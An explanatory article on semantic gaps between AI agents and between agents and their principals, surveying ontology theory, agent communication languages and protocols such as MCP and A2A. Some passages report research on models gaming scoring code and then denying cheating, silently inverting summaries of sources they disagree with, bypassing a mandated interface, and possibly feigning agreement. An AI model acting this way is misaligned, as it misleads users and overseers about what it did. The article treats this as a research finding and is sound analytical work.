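# Semantic gaps between artificial agents, and between agents and the people they act for

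## What is a semantic gap between agents?

Artificial agents are programs that pursue tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, and many now work by sending one another messages. A semantic gap is a difference between what the sender of a message means and what the receiver takes it to mean. Even when a message arrives complete, and the receiver can parse it and has every word in its vocabulary, the receiver may do something other than what the sender asked for. Semantic gaps can also occur between an agent and the person or organisation it works for.

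*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for certifying that two agents use a term the same way. In its example, a policy agent, which decides what a system should look out for, tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent applies "high-risk" to any case that gives cause for concern, but the execution agent applies it only to severe cases. With invented numbers as an illustration, the policy agent would flag 300 out of 1,000 cases, while the execution agent flags only 40 of those 300.

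The execution agent then returns a correctly formatted list of 40 case numbers, all belonging to real cases. If the policy agent checks the list, it finds 40 cases that it would also call high-risk. By the policy agent's standard, the list contains no false alarms but omits 260 high-risk cases, catching only 13 per cent of the total. To discover this, someone would have to look through the 960 cases missing from the list, about 27 per cent of which are high-risk by that standard. If the roles were reversed, the sender would notice the gap sooner, because it would expect 40 cases and receive 300, including 260 that it would not call high-risk. Schoenegger and colleagues describe the mismatch as invisible until a breach occurs, which fits missed cases better than surplus ones.

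The software raises no error, because none of it checks for this kind of fault. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compare 18 protocols for communication between agents, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. They find mature support for delivering messages and checking their structure, but little for checking that the sender and receiver interpret them the same way. Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield", which such protocols transport and parse correctly, though a human travel agent would ask which Springfield. The high-risk case is worse in one respect, because the execution agent uses "high-risk" in only one sense and has no cue that another exists, whereas anyone who knows of several Springfields has a reason to ask.

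### The basic terms

A term's extension is the set of cases it applies to. The extension of "high-risk" contains 300 of the 1,000 cases for the policy agent and 40 for the execution agent. A description of what an artificial agent "means" by a word starts with where the agent applies the word and what it does as a result. This use of "means" implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life.

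Two agents will rarely have exactly the same extension for a word of any interest, so a definition needs some tolerance. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, writes M for the meaning that a speaker sought to communicate and M̂ for the meaning that the listener reconstructed, and counts a misunderstanding wherever

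d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

Here d measures the distance between the two meanings, and τ is the point at which that distance would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. Abbaschian leaves both quantities unspecified. In the high-risk example, a natural choice for d is the number of cases that the two agents would decide differently, which is 260. If the people who run the system can tolerate 20 such cases, a difference of 260 is a misunderstanding, but a disagreement over three borderline cases is not.

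This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone notices the gap or on how well the message was transmitted. Information theory measures transmission by the conditional entropy H(X | Y), the uncertainty that remains about the message X after the signal Y arrives. This is zero for a text that arrives intact, yet the agents still differ over 260 cases.

An agent's ontology is the kinds of things and relations that it distinguishes, whether a designer wrote them down or a model learned them implicitly from data. The agent can apply a word only by using these distinctions. Suppose the policy agent grades cases as routine, concerning or severe, while the execution agent grades them only as severe or not severe. The grade "concerning" then has no exact counterpart in the execution agent's ontology. This is an ontology mismatch, and adding a note that "high-risk" includes concerning cases would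 not repair it, because the execution agent has no "concerning" grade.

Risk also differs from most of the information in a case file. The amount and date of a payment are observables, which means that a party with access to the file can see their values directly. Risk is a latent variable, which an agent has to infer from other information. Two parties who disagree about the value of an observable can look it up together, but they can't settle a disagreement about a latent variable that way. Whether something is observable depends on the party, since the policy agent may see customer complaints that never reach the execution agent. Semantic gaps can also affect observables. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, identifies field names, status flags and units as vocabulary that counterparties share but give different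 operational meanings. For example, the meaning of an instruction to flag every payment above 10,000 depends on whether the column holds euros or cents.

The agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. In the example, the principal could be a bank's compliance department. The department has its own extension for "high-risk", which may match neither agent's.

### Two senses of "grounding"

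In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five uses of the word "grounding" in research on meaning in machines, two of which matter here. Referential grounding, also called symbol grounding, is whatever connects a representation to the things it is about, such as the word "Paris" to the city. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a machine that handles only symbols could have such a connection. Communicative or conversational grounding is what speakers do to establish that they have understood each other, such as asking for clarification, rephrasing and confirming.

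*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) finds a related split between fields. Language-processing research mostly uses "grounding" to mean linking concepts to a context such as a knowledge base or an image, while cognitive science uses it to mean building common ground between people. The paper argues that the cognitive-science definition already includes the language-processing one. Coelho Mollo and Millière keep symbol grounding and conversational grounding apart, and the high-risk example supports this distinction, since a pair of agents can have either without the other. Each agent's use of "high-risk" may already connect to the world, in that the agent sorts files consistently by features of the actual case, but the two agents lack any exchange that could reveal the difference between their uses. Two agents could also agree that "high-risk" means a rating of four or more, and confirm this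 to each other, while the ratings have no connection with how any case turns out.

The two kinds of grounding depend on each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that speakers can connect the same expression to the world in different ways because they differ in perception, knowledge and concepts, so they can align their uses only by working together in conversation. Even people sometimes fail at this. Abbaschian warns that apparent acceptance may hide a misunderstanding and that people readily take silence for agreement. He cites a study by N. Li and colleagues of about 13,000 referring expressions in recorded dialogues about maps. Speakers who seemed to have agreed on a landmark sometimes had different ones in mind, particularly where one map showed more copies of the landmark than the other. Abbaschian treats this result as only suggestive because a language model did much of the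 annotation.

### Misunderstanding, missing concept and disregard

At least three quite different faults in the execution agent would produce the same list of 40 cases.

The execution agent may have misunderstood the term "high-risk". It can tell concerning cases from routine ones, but it applies the term only to the severe ones. Or it may lack the concept. Suppose the policy agent counts a case as high-risk when it belongs to a pattern across several accounts, but the execution agent reads files one at a time and has learned nothing about such patterns. It then flags the closest match it can recognize, the 40 files that look alarming on their own. Finally, the agent may be able to pick out all 300 cases but disregard the request and flag only 40, perhaps because its training rewarded short lists.

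Misunderstanding and a missing concept are both semantic gaps, but disregard is not. Abbaschian likewise excludes cases where a listener understands a message correctly and then rejects it. These problems need different remedies. A definition corrects a misunderstanding, but it does little for an agent that lacks the concept until the agent has learned to draw the distinction. Explaining the word again does not help when the problem is disregard.

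Even a complete description of a failure may not be enough to identify its cause. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent that manages a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that the substation is within technical limits but still too fragile for a full load. The communications agent announces that power is back and that residents may resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout. Reid and colleagues attribute this to the agents having different definitions of "stable", but the communications agent would have made the same announcement if it had no concept of a substation that works but cannot yet bear a full load.

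There is also evidence that AI systems sometimes disregard what users want even when they understand it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes systems that exploit bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores on test tasks. The same systems disavow cheating when asked about it and show awareness that users do not want it, so METR concludes that they are not cheating because of an inability to understand the user.

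*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which 22 versions of language models summarised 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair followed the same template, but one made a claim that agreed with what the models hold to be true and the other made a claim that conflicted with it. A faithful summary reports the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. When simply asked for a summary, every model was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop, from about 99 per cent to 66.7 per cent. Lack of skill does not explain the drop, because all the models summarised the documents they agreed with almost faultlessly.

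In one of these failures, which Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, the summary states the opposite of the source and gives the reader no sign of it. For one open model, Tulu-3 70B, silent inversions rose from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent of the safety-related documents after a training stage that teaches a model to prefer some responses over others. Visible hedging rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent.

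This may be disregard, but a model might also have misunderstood "summarise" to include correcting what is false. The reasoning that some models wrote before their summaries only partly settles which explanation is right. In about 65 per cent of its traces, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and declined to report it, which is consistent with a model replacing the task with a different one. GPT-4o's most common failure came with reasoning about structure and style that never mentioned truth, so it doesn't help an observer choose between the explanations. The clearest sign of disregard would be a trace in which the model commits to a faithful summary, followed by a summary that departs from the source, and Zahraei and colleagues have a category for this.

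The line is no easier to draw when agents act instead of summarising. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misbehaviour by agents, scores what a model did separately from how fully it reasoned about its situation. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved, they had more often reasoned about the situation in part than in full, so an agent can misbehave without grasping everything at stake. In one run, an agent received an email that made a system's primary web interface mandatory, but it assigned work through a programmatic interface because this was efficient and the interface was still live, according to its stated reasoning. The benchmark's judge recorded a subversion of control, though an agent that thought "primary" left other routes open would have done the same thing.

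The general reason is that an observer sees only the agent's act, which depends jointly on how the agent reads the instruction, which distinctions it can draw and what it is trying to achieve. An agent that obediently follows a narrow reading of the instruction looks the same as one that reluctantly follows a broad reading. More data of the same kind does not help, because all three explanations predict about 400 flags in 10,000 similar cases.

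Asking the execution agent whether a case it left unflagged is high-risk can help identify the cause. A "yes" would suggest disregard, while a "no" would leave either misunderstanding or a missing concept. A fuller definition might then separate those two, because only an agent that has the concept can apply the definition correctly to new cases. But the agent's answers are also behaviour, and an agent that disregards instructions may also misreport. Schoenegger and colleagues assume honest answers in their protocol. They acknowledge that an agent could feign agreement, but they think the planning this requires is probably beyond current systems, though they did not test this.

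### Between agents, and between agent and principal

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* names both gaps. "Semantic divergence" is the gap between counterparties that use the same vocabulary differently. The "specification-execution gap" is the gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it at runtime. A single system can have both gaps, and they can conflict.

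Agreement between agents is not, by itself, evidence that they are doing what their principal wants. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the compliance department would flag 120 of the 1,000 cases, including all 40 that the execution agent flags, and that all 120 are among the policy agent's 300. The policy agent then differs from the department on 180 cases and the execution agent on 80, while the agents differ from each other on 260. If an engineer makes the execution agent adopt the policy agent's reading, the agents no longer disagree, but the number of cases the system handles differently from what the department wants rises from 80 to 180. The department might still welcome the change if it considers a missed case much worse than a needless flag, since the change eliminates 80 misses and adds 180 needless flags.

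Both gaps arise when a message leaves out a detail and the receiver fills it in from its own training and context. The message doesn't record what the receiver chose. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent told to "set the counter" may set a different counter, or a different value, from the one the sender meant. An agent built on a language model may invent the missing detail where a person would ask. Reid and colleagues add that the same difficulties apply between agents and humans.

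The gap between an agent and its principal is usually harder to measure than the gap between two agents. An engineer can run two agents over the same 1,000 files in an afternoon, but a department that uses agents probably doesn't have time to judge every file itself. The department may also have no settled view to compare with. Abbaschian lists speakers who start talking before their meaning is settled as a separate source of misunderstanding, and a compliance officer may well work out what counts as high-risk only when a doubtful file comes up. The figure of 120 is a simplification to the extent that the department's view is unsettled.

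People are also less inclined to correct a machine. A survey of twelve languages, cited by Abbaschian, found that when people talk to each other, someone interrupts about once every 1.4 minutes to sort out a problem of hearing or understanding. In an experiment by Corti and Gillespie, participants did this less often when they knew that the words they were responding to came from an artificial agent.

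## Why do different communities give the same word different meanings?

A group working on one kind of problem describes the world in terms that suit that problem and leaves out what the work does not need. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, calls the result a conceptualisation, which consists of the objects and concepts the group presumes to exist in its area of interest and the relations between them. He defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice this is a list of terms, each with a plain-language description and formal rules, called axioms, that limit how a program may use it. A program may also have a conceptualisation that nobody has written down, but this would not be an ontology in Gruber's sense.

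Gruber wanted separately built programs to exchange knowledge, so he defined agreement by behaviour alone. A program commits to an ontology if its observable actions are logically consistent with the ontology's definitions. This requirement is weak, as one of his sample definitions shows. It says that "connects" can relate two things only if both are components of a device and neither is part of the other. An electrician who uses "connects" for parts that share a wire satisfies the definition, and so does a mechanic who uses it for parts that share a bolt. The definition rules out some pairs of things but doesn't determine which of the remaining pairs are connected.

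Gruber acknowledges this limit. He notes in a footnote that it is really the programmers who commit to using terms consistently, and he lists two questions that a common ontology does not answer: how groups of people reach consensus on a conceptualisation, and how anyone can define a term outside its context of use.

### Same axioms, different meanings

Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, put the difference between a written definition and an intended meaning into mathematical form. An earlier textbook account described a conceptualisation by listing the things that stand in each relation, such as which block is above which on a table. Guarino objected that a list of this kind describes only one arrangement of the blocks, whereas the meaning of "above" covers any arrangement. He therefore represents the meaning of a relation between n things as a function

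ρ: W → 2^(Dⁿ)

Here D is the set of things under discussion and W is the set of possible situations. For each situation, ρ gives the relation's extension, the set of all groups of n things that stand in the relation. A conceptualisation consists of D, W and a set of these functions.

In logic, a model assigns an extension to each word in a vocabulary. A community's intended models are the assignments that its functions produce in some possible situation. Axioms exclude some assignments, ideally leaving only the intended ones, but Guarino points out that they usually leave others as well.

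Two communities can share a vocabulary and accept the same axioms but still give a word different meanings. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, grade two patients, Ana and Ben, by number. Either Ana or Ben is in greater danger. Grade 1 marks the patient in greater danger at North and the patient in less danger at South. Both hospitals treat the patient in greater danger first. They share a vocabulary of two terms, "has grade 1" and "goes first", and accept the same two axioms: exactly one patient has grade 1, and exactly one patient goes first.

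| Has grade 1 | Goes first | Which hospital intends this model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | North, if Ana is in greater danger |
| Ben | Ben | North, if Ben is in greater danger |
| Ben | Ana | South, if Ana is in greater danger |
| Ana | Ben | South, if Ben is in greater danger |

The axioms permit all four models. North intends two of them, and South intends the other two. A program that checked either hospital's records against the axioms would find no errors. But if South transfers both patients with their grades, North will treat them in the wrong order.

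Guarino gives an example of two systems with different axioms. Both sets of axioms permit some of the same models, but the systems share no intended models. Engineers who merged the systems because of the overlap would join two vocabularies whose intended meanings never agree.

North could expose the problem by proposing another axiom, "the patient with grade 1 goes first", which excludes both of South's models. This works only because the vocabulary includes "goes first". Without that term, the two hospitals have the same intended models: either Ana has grade 1 or Ben does. They would still disagree about who has grade 1 in each situation, but no axiom could separate them, because every axiom that holds in North's models also holds in South's. Guarino notes that, in general, a set of intended models characterises a conceptualisation only weakly, because it doesn't record which situation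 each model belongs to.

A richer vocabulary reduces the problem but takes more work to write and makes automated reasoning harder. Guarino therefore sees a use for coarse ontologies, which have few axioms, among users who already agree on the conceptualisation. This helps explain why communities come to use the same word differently without noticing. South's staff don't need an axiom for which end of the scale is urgent because they learned it in their first week, but an outsider with only the written definitions hasn't had that training.

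Guarino recommends that system builders agree on a single top-level ontology of very general concepts, such as time, object and event, and use them to define specialised terms. That would settle some disputes, but the two hospitals could agree on what time and events are and still number their grades in opposite directions.

### Kinds of mismatch

Differences between vocabularies take several common forms.

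| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Sales staff use "client" for a company that pays them, while network engineers use it for a program that contacts a server. |
| Unit | One program writes a force in pounds, and another reads the figure as newtons. |
| Scope | The security desk counts contractors as "employees", but the payroll office does not. |
| Granularity | One clinic records "diabetes", while another records type 1 or type 2. |
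| Context | "By Friday" ends at a different moment in Tokyo than in London. |

The "high-risk" example is a mismatch of scope. Some mismatches are much easier to repair than others. Once someone notices a difference in units, a fixed factor converts every figure exactly. A difference in granularity may allow conversion in only one direction. A program can turn "type 1" into "diabetes", but it can't recover the type from a record that never contained it. Software that searches for correspondences between two ontologies has the same limitation.

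A mismatch of units contributed to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999. According to NASA's safety bulletin *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), the craft sent data to Earth after certain small manoeuvres so that software on the ground could calculate its new position. The ground software used English units, while the onboard software used metric ones. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a program that treats pounds as newtons, or the reverse, gets the force wrong by that factor. The resulting errors in the calculated trajectory brought the orbiter about 170 km too close to the surface, where NASA believes atmospheric forces destroyed it.

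The numbers were observables, and they would have passed a format check. In the NASA release that SpaceNews carried, Arthur Stephenson, who chaired the investigation board, names the failed translation of English units into metric ones as the root cause of the mission's failure. But the mismatch was not the only cause. The release also lists eight contributing factors, including inconsistent communication within the project and the lack of a complete end-to-end check of the navigation software.

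There were also warning signs. *Mars Orbiter Failure*, an account on a University of Cincinnati website, reports that the planned altitude was 226 km, but that in the week before arrival the navigation team thought it might be only 150 to 170 km. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Stone, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, stresses the failure to recognise and correct a simple error.

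### What language models change

Gruber and Guarino wrote about systems whose designers chose the terms. An agent built on a language model learns most of its vocabulary from a vast body of text, much of which was also used to train other companies' models. Agents from different companies therefore share much everyday usage and can discuss an invoice without anyone first writing an ontology of invoices, but gaps in meaning are harder to notice. A traditional program reports an error when it encounters a term outside its vocabulary, while a language model will usually settle on a plausible interpretation and continue.

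Organisations can apply the same everyday term differently. One company's system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads before it starts work, may define "urgent" as due within a day. A supplier's prompt may define it as due within a week, and neither agent sees the other's prompt. Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, can create the same difference without any written definition. A model fine-tuned on an insurer's past decisions may learn that insurer's threshold for a "suspicious" claim. Agents can also pick up different meanings from the company data they consult during a task. One database may count someone as an "active customer" if they bought something this year, while another may require that they logged in this month.

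Separate updates can also undo an agreement about what a term means. Two agents may apply a term the same way in March and differently in June because one company has replaced its model, though their messages may look the same as before. Such a change over time in how an agent applies a term is called semantic drift.

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, argues that differences in meaning are normal wherever agents are autonomous. Each agent has its own internal language, no authority can make these languages uniform without the agents' consent, and even shared words may mean different things to different agents. He describes a trade-off in choosing a common language. A small vocabulary can give each word a precise meaning, but the receiver may misunderstand it unless both sides have agreed on the same version. A broad vocabulary lets agents explain themselves and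 work around missing words, but this may not succeed. Language models have a broad vocabulary, so they are well placed to discuss a difference in meaning once one of them detects a possible difference.

Burgess argues the point but doesn't measure it. The summarising experiment by Zahraei and colleagues gives some indirect evidence, since Tulu-3 70B inverted its sources far more often after one training stage. Copies of the model from before and after that stage could therefore handle the same request for a summary differently, though perhaps because the later copy disregards the request rather than because it interprets "summarise" differently.

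### How many failures come from differences in meaning?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven software frameworks, many built for programming, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Six expert annotators read recordings of the agents' conversations, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. In the April 2025 version of the study, which covers more than 200 recordings, six of the systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. These systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

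Flaws in the designers' specification of the system, or agents departing from it, made up 41.8 per cent of the recorded failures. Problems between agents made up 36.9 per cent, and poor checking of the work made up 21.3 per cent. None of the 14 failure types is a difference in meaning. The closest are failing to ask for clarification (11.7 per cent) and withholding information (1.7 per cent).

The sum of these two figures is not the share of semantic failures. An agent may fail to ask for clarification when a password is missing, which has nothing to do with the meaning of a word. An annotator might also record a semantic failure, such as the short list in the "high-risk" example, as disobedience to the task specification, or might not notice it.

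The study's clearer measurement of a semantic gap comes from its own annotators. When three of them applied the first draft of the failure types to the same five recordings, their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their differences and split, merged and reworded the definitions. After three rounds, about ten hours in total, agreement reached 0.88. Even experts on the same project, working from the same written definitions, needed to talk through actual cases before they used the labels in the same way.

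Some failures happen before meaning is at issue. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors in AgentVerse, a system in which a language model must first recruit a set number of agents by listing them in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, format errors made up 52.9 per cent of the failures on one set of exam questions and 57.4 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The rest were wrong answers.

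A newer study, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, uses much stronger models and a setting in which private differences between agents matter more. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the software company Salesforce, analysed more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for its own principal and had instructions and documents that the others could not see. The study identifies 20 types of failure. One of its four categories is called "grounding", which here means whether agents have the same picture of each other's files and records, not whether they use words in the same way.

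Several of its cases could nonetheless involve a semantic gap. One agent reported that it had no access to the web because its browser tool was off, although it could fetch pages with a script. It may have taken "access" to mean access through the browser, or it may have misjudged its own abilities. In a legal task, an agent listed an expert report as "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. The statement is true if it means "not among my files", but a client would probably think the report was missing. When agents passed on part of a task, they often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits that the principal had set, such as a price ceiling. Shekkizhar and colleagues show that such failures occur but do not estimate how often, and they relied on automated tagging for much of the analysis.

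They also found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. A mistaken report of "no access" could therefore spread through a team and discourage further attempts. Replacing the messaging protocol with a direct relay did not systematically change the results. In joint filings, some successful agents compared their texts line by line before submitting them. This catches differences between the filed terms, but not two parties reading identical terms differently.

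## Can a standard agent language guarantee shared meaning?

Long before language models, researchers tried to prevent misreadings between agents by giving them a standard language with formally defined messages. One such language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), dates from the early 1990s. Its successor, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes FIPA-ACL as the first organised effort to standardise communication across the agent community.

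Both languages draw on speech-act theory, which treats saying something as a kind of action. Each message has a performative, which identifies the action, and content, which is what the action concerns. In an example from lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), the question "is the door closed?" has the same content as the statement "the door is closed" but a different performative.

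Suppose the policy agent in the "high-risk" example wants to tell the execution agent that case 417 is high-risk. The main parts of the message look much the same in either language.

| Part of the message | KQML | FIPA-ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | tell | inform |
| Content | case 417 is high-risk | case 417 is high-risk |
| Language of the content | for example, Prolog | for example, FIPA's own SL |
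| Ontology | bank-risk | bank-risk |

The performative keeps the receiver from mistaking a statement for a request, and the language field specifies how to parse the content. The ontology field identifies the vocabulary that "high-risk" belongs to.

### What "inform" means

FIPA (2002) published a library of 22 performatives with formal definitions. When agent i informs agent j of a proposition φ, the definition gives a precondition and an intended effect:

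Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means j already believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means j is unsure but leans one way. The sender must therefore believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender aims to make the receiver believe φ too. FIPA builds other performatives from this one. Both "agree" and "accept-proposal" inform the receiver of an intention, and they differ formally only in which agent will carry out the action.

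The receiver can still disbelieve a message. Similarly, FIPA notes that an agent may ignore a request to stop an action.

In the example, the policy agent believes that case 417 is "high-risk", meaning that it gives cause for concern, and thinks the execution agent has no view. After receiving the message, the execution agent also believes that the case is "high-risk", but understands this to mean that it is severe. The exchange appears to satisfy the definition, but the agents now believe different things about the case. The formula cannot represent this outcome because it uses the same φ for both agents' beliefs, which is correct only if φ expresses the same proposition for both.

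The ontology field names a vocabulary but doesn't ensure that agents agree on what its terms mean. Two agents that use the vocabulary "bank-risk" share its written definitions, but they can still apply them differently, as the hospitals with opposite grading scales did. If the receiver uses another vocabulary, the field shows the difference but doesn't help the agents relate their terms. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, call the field "merely a label" for this reason.

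FIPA also provides a "not-understood" message, the only performative that every compliant agent must implement. It is useful when an agent receives a term it has no meaning for. But the execution agent has a meaning for "high-risk", so it has no reason to send the message.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

In 1998, two computer scientists objected that outsiders could not tell whether an agent was using such a language correctly. One of them, Munindar Singh, argued in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* that definitions based on private mental states do not suit systems whose agents come from different builders. If "inform" requires the sender to believe what it states, checking a message requires knowing the sender's beliefs, and a competitor's agent is unlikely to reveal them.

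Michael Wooldridge, in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, treated the issue as a problem of checking a program against a specification. Even with an agent's complete source code, an inspector would need a rule for identifying beliefs from the program's internal state, and nobody has such a rule for arbitrary programs. Language-model agents present the same difficulty, since an inspector can't get an agreed list of an agent's beliefs from its weights or its written reasoning.

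In practice, developers could use FIPA messages without their formal meaning. JADE, a platform for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the language's semantics into account. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an extension to the platform. One of the extension's basic checks is that an "inform" message contains a proposition and not an action. This catches a malformed message, but it can't establish that the sender believes the proposition.

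Singh proposed basing meaning on public commitments instead. Work in this tradition often writes a commitment as

C(x, y, p, q)

which means that agent x is committed to agent y to bring about q if p holds. An "inform" commits the sender to the truth of the content, and an "agree" commits it to an action. Suppose the execution agent agrees to return a list of all high-risk cases by Friday if it receives the files by Wednesday. Anyone with access to the messages can determine that the commitment exists and whether a list arrived on time. They don't need to know what the agent believes.

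This makes it easier to hold agents from different companies accountable for what they say, but it loses some information, because a sender that states a falsehood breaks the same commitment whether it lied or was mistaken. Commitments also give a sender less direct help than the older approach in deciding what to say. Wooldridge and colleagues trace the older approach to Cohen and Perrault, who in 1979 defined speech acts by their preconditions and effects, as planning programs do for physical actions. An agent that wants another to believe φ can then search for a message with that effect.

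Commitments don't remove the semantic gap either. When the list of 40 cases arrives on Friday, the policy agent may say the execution agent broke its commitment by leaving out 260 cases, while the execution agent says it listed every high-risk case. An arbitrator could consult a public record of the promise but would still have to decide what "high-risk" covers. The agents could avoid this by committing to something easy to check, such as listing every case with more than three late payments, although late payments are only a rough guide to risk.

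### Why formal ontologies saw little use

Researchers also tried to describe online services formally enough for software to find and combine them. OWL-S, submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, let a provider describe a service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects using terms from an ontology. A travel agent program could then, in principle, find an unfamiliar airline's booking service and work out how to use it.

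Few developers adopted such systems. Yuan and colleagues blame the systems' complexity, the effort of maintaining ontologies and poor compatibility with ordinary web interfaces. They also say languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL rely too heavily on handcrafted ontologies for open-ended settings. Fleming and colleagues also criticize the overhead of FIPA's formal languages for message content.

Companies and developers probably also had little incentive to use formal descriptions. An airline had to do the work of writing one up front, but benefited only if customers had software that could reason with it. A developer who needed a single booking service could read its documentation and write the connection by hand. The descriptions also had to be maintained. If a bank changed its threshold for "high-risk", it would have to update the ontology too, or its agents would keep exchanging messages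 based on the old threshold.

### What MCP and A2A leave to the models

The protocols that language-model agents now use are much simpler. Under Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server publishes a list of the tools it offers, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts. The agent reads the list and calls a tool through JSON-RPC, a standard message format for asking another program to run a function.

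A schema for a tool named "book_flight" can require a date and an airport code and reject a call that lacks either. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that both sides have the same idea of what a booking involves. One side might take "book" to mean holding a seat, and the other, paying for one. The tool's description can explain the difference, but the agent's model has to interpret the description.

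Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate work to one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its capabilities, its address and the credentials it requires. Each task has an identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "failed", so both agents can follow its progress. A2A does not require agents to share an ontology. A receiving agent may ask for clarification before it acts, but only if its model detects that the request is unclear.

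Neither protocol defines a message by the sender's beliefs, so both specify less than FIPA did, and Singh's and Wooldridge's objection does not apply to them.

Yuan and colleagues survey 18 protocols, including MCP and A2A, in terms of three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer gives them a format, and the semantic layer helps agents interpret them in the same way. They assess the semantic layer by checking for support for clarification, shared context and verification. At least 12 of the protocols explicitly support schemas, but at least 10 offer little or no support for clarification. MCP has little or no support for any of the three semantic functions. They single out A2A, Agora and PXP as having relatively explicit semantic support.

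The reviewers based these ratings on their own reading, mostly of official specifications, and their account of A2A is not entirely consistent. They first use the request for a flight to Springfield as an example of what current protocols cannot repair, and later as an example of A2A repairing an ambiguity. A2A gives an agent a way to ask "Which Springfield?", but doesn't make it ask. The sample is also mixed, and includes PXP, a structured exchange between a person and a language model analysing data together, and a theoretical model of robots agreeing on coordinates.

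With Agora, two agents discuss a new kind of task in natural language, then write down what they have agreed in a protocol document, rather than using a fixed vocabulary. Later messages cite the document by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the text, so the agents can't unknowingly rely on different versions. A matching hash proves that both agents have the same text, though they may still read it differently. Sander and colleagues find that two of the nine protocols in their sample negotiate schemas while running.

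LMOS, the Eclipse Foundation's Language Model Operating System protocol, comes closer to the older goal of guaranteeing shared meaning. It describes agents and tools in JSON-LD, a data format in which each term can link to a definition on the web, so an agent's "book_flight" can point to an entry in a formal travel ontology. LMOS also describes every interaction as a property to read or change, an action to invoke or an event to follow, and it lets agents negotiate which protocol to use.

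These links improve on FIPA's ontology field because they can identify individual terms, so two agents can tell when they use the same word for different entries. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless rate LMOS as only partly supporting clarification.

### A proposed semantic layer

Some engineers want to add definitions of this kind to existing protocols. In April 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at AsiaInfo Technologies, a Chinese software company, proposed a semantic layer that A2A and similar protocols could carry. They submitted the proposal, *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual draft, so it represents their own views and the IETF has not adopted it. Such drafts expire after six months.

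Under the proposal, a sender attaches an "envelope" that identifies an ontology and its version, the capability needed and the goal of the task. The envelope can also tie a word to a concept. In a request to translate a technical document, for example, it can link "LLM" to "large language model" so the receiver does not read it as Master of Laws.

The April draft claimed to enable "deterministic semantic interoperability across domains". When two agents used different ontologies, software could propose a mapping between them and score it from 0 to 1. In one example, an agent looking for a summary of a radiology report finds a service that summarises clinical notes. The mapping scores 0.91, which the draft treats as enough to match the two services. The score doesn't show what the summary would leave out, which a radiologist might want to know.

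In October, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) issued a stricter version under the same title. A high score can now suggest a mapping but can't establish that two agents are compatible. The receiver must reach one of three results:

- "Compatible" means that it has validated all the required terms and constraints.
- "Incompatible" means that it has found a conflict.
- "Indeterminate" means that it could not complete the check.

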